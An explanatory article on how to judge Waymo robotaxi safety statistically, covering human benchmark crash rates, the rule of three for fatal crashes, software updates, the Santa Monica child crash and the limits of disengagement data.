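The average human crash rate counts drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues consider this a fair description of how people drive, but they warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

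Swiss Re, an insurance company working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

Self-driving cars can also be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that self-driving cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles at the time, so the result is weak evidence about its present cars.

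### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The US had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. The US rate has been falling since 2021, and at 1.1 the fleet would need 273 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated 275 million miles using a rate of 1.09. They estimated that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

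The national rate is a poor benchmark for robotaxis because it includes freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. On surface streets in Waymo's areas, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show a lower rate.

But at least one crash has been fatal. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Even if the Waymo was not at fault, a comparison that counts human drivers' crashes regardless of fault has to count this one too. Each fatal crash increases the mileage needed to show that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

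| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 525 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 646 million | 352 million |

One fatal crash in 271 million miles would have put Waymo's cars just below the local human rate for fatal crashes, but two would not have. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

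### New software and new cities

The rule of three assumes that the same driver covered all the miles, but Waymo keeps changing its software. At about four million miles a week, a release that stays in use for eight weeks covers 32 million miles. If nobody died in that time, the upper bound on the release's death rate would be 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost eight times the US average.

Restarting the crash count with each release is too strict because most of the software carries over, but pooling all releases can hide a new fault, such as the one the August 2025 release introduced with school buses. A compromise is to subtract older totals from newer ones to get the rate for the recent period. Tucson.com reported that Waymo's injury crash rate in Phoenix was 0.58 per million miles up to December 2025. The rate up to June 2026 was 0.56. This implies about 12 injury crashes in the 23.5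 million miles between those dates, or 0.5 per million, so there is no sign that newer software made injury crashes more common there.

When a company expands to a new city, its early crash rate there is similarly uncertain. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this came from two crashes in about half a million miles, too few to show whether Waymo was more or less safe. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

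Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there. This avoids drawing conclusions from a handful of crashes, but it also means the comparison doesn't cover a new city's first months. Adding such a city to the total would reveal little, because even if the cars crashed ten times as often during their first million miles there, the overall rate would rise by only about 3%.

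### The child in Santa Monica

Companies can also compare a single crash with what a human driver would have done, as Waymo did after its car struck the child in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She ran between her car and the SUV in front of it, into the path of the Waymo coming the other way. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was empty. It was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

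Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car hit at under 6 mph, while a modelled human driver would have hit at about 14 mph. Such a model estimates when the driver would start to brake, then calculates how much the car would slow before impact.

If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared from 17 mph, slowing to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres and slowing to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The human must therefore start braking 2 metres later, which at 17 mph is a delay of about a quarter of a second. This is a plausible advantage for a computer, but the result is sensitive to the assumed human reaction time. Waymo (2022) describes its response-time model as peer-reviewed, and researchers can test such a model against recordings of real drivers. That test would not establish how fast a human would have approached the queue.

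If the human driver takes 0.8 seconds to react and hits the girl at 14 mph, she must have appeared about 7.2 metres ahead. Approaching at 12 mph, the same driver would have travelled 4.3 metres before braking and another 1.8 metres while braking, stopping about a metre short of her.

Koopman objects to such claims in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* because a careful driver would have responded to the risk before the child appeared. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) likewise examines whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

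Investigators could measure how fast people drive past that queue on school mornings. If most of them do 20 mph, Waymo's comparison makes human drivers look better than they are. If careful drivers do 10 mph, the comparison leaves out their main advantage, which is their lower speed. The crash was the second recorded contact between a Waymo and a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, and two events are too few to calculate a useful rate.

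### Why disengagements are a poor measure

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. The number of miles a company drives between disengagements depends heavily on the test driver and the route, so it is an unreliable way to rank companies.

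A cautious test driver might take control from the software 100 times, when only two of those situations would have ended in a crash. A less cautious driver at another company might take control ten times, when five of those situations would have ended in a crash. The second company would report a tenth as many disengagements, even though its software made more mistakes that would have caused a crash. A company can also report fewer disengagements by testing on empty roads.

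It is more informative to simulate what would have happened if the human driver hadn't taken over. Waymo did this for *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. Across all the real and simulated collisions, its software ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulation where a car cut in and immediately braked. But the results depend on how the simulation models other road users' reactions, which outsiders can't easily check.

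### What crash rates leave out

Waymo reported no collisions in its filing for the school bus recall, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so those illegal passes did not raise its crash rate. A stalled robotaxi that delays an ambulance doesn't raise the rate either, even if the delay harms the patient. The comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as one between two other cars swerving around a stopped Waymo.

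An average crash rate can also obscure a failure that affects many cars at once. Suppose a software fault caused ten injury crashes in one city in a single day. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, so these crashes would raise its yearly rate by only 0.05 per million miles, from 0.67 to 0.72. Confidence intervals are also usually calculated as if crashes were independent, so they understate the uncertainty if one fault can cause many crashes.

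### Safer on average, worse in one category

A robotaxi can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous than they are in a rare situation. The next table gives hypothetical injury crash rates per 100 million miles.

| Situation | Human drivers | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| All other driving | 370 | 65 |
| Police officer directing traffic | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 371 | 70 |

The robotaxi has 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but five times as many where an officer is directing traffic. Such scenes would have to become about 76 times as common before it lost its overall advantage. Replacing human drivers with these robotaxis would prevent about 300 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and fixing how they handle these scenes would prevent four more.

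Finding such a weakness in real data takes many miles of driving. Teoh and colleagues counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer around cyclists or much more dangerous. Waymo's larger data set now has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 predicted by its benchmark.

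Researchers also need crash categories that could reveal the problem. Over 271 million miles, the hypothetical robotaxi would have about 14 crashes where an officer was directing traffic, compared with three for human drivers. But Waymo's crash types cover who or what collided and how, not whether an officer was present. If all 11 extra crashes happened at intersections, adding them to Waymo's real intersection total would change its 96% reduction to 94%.
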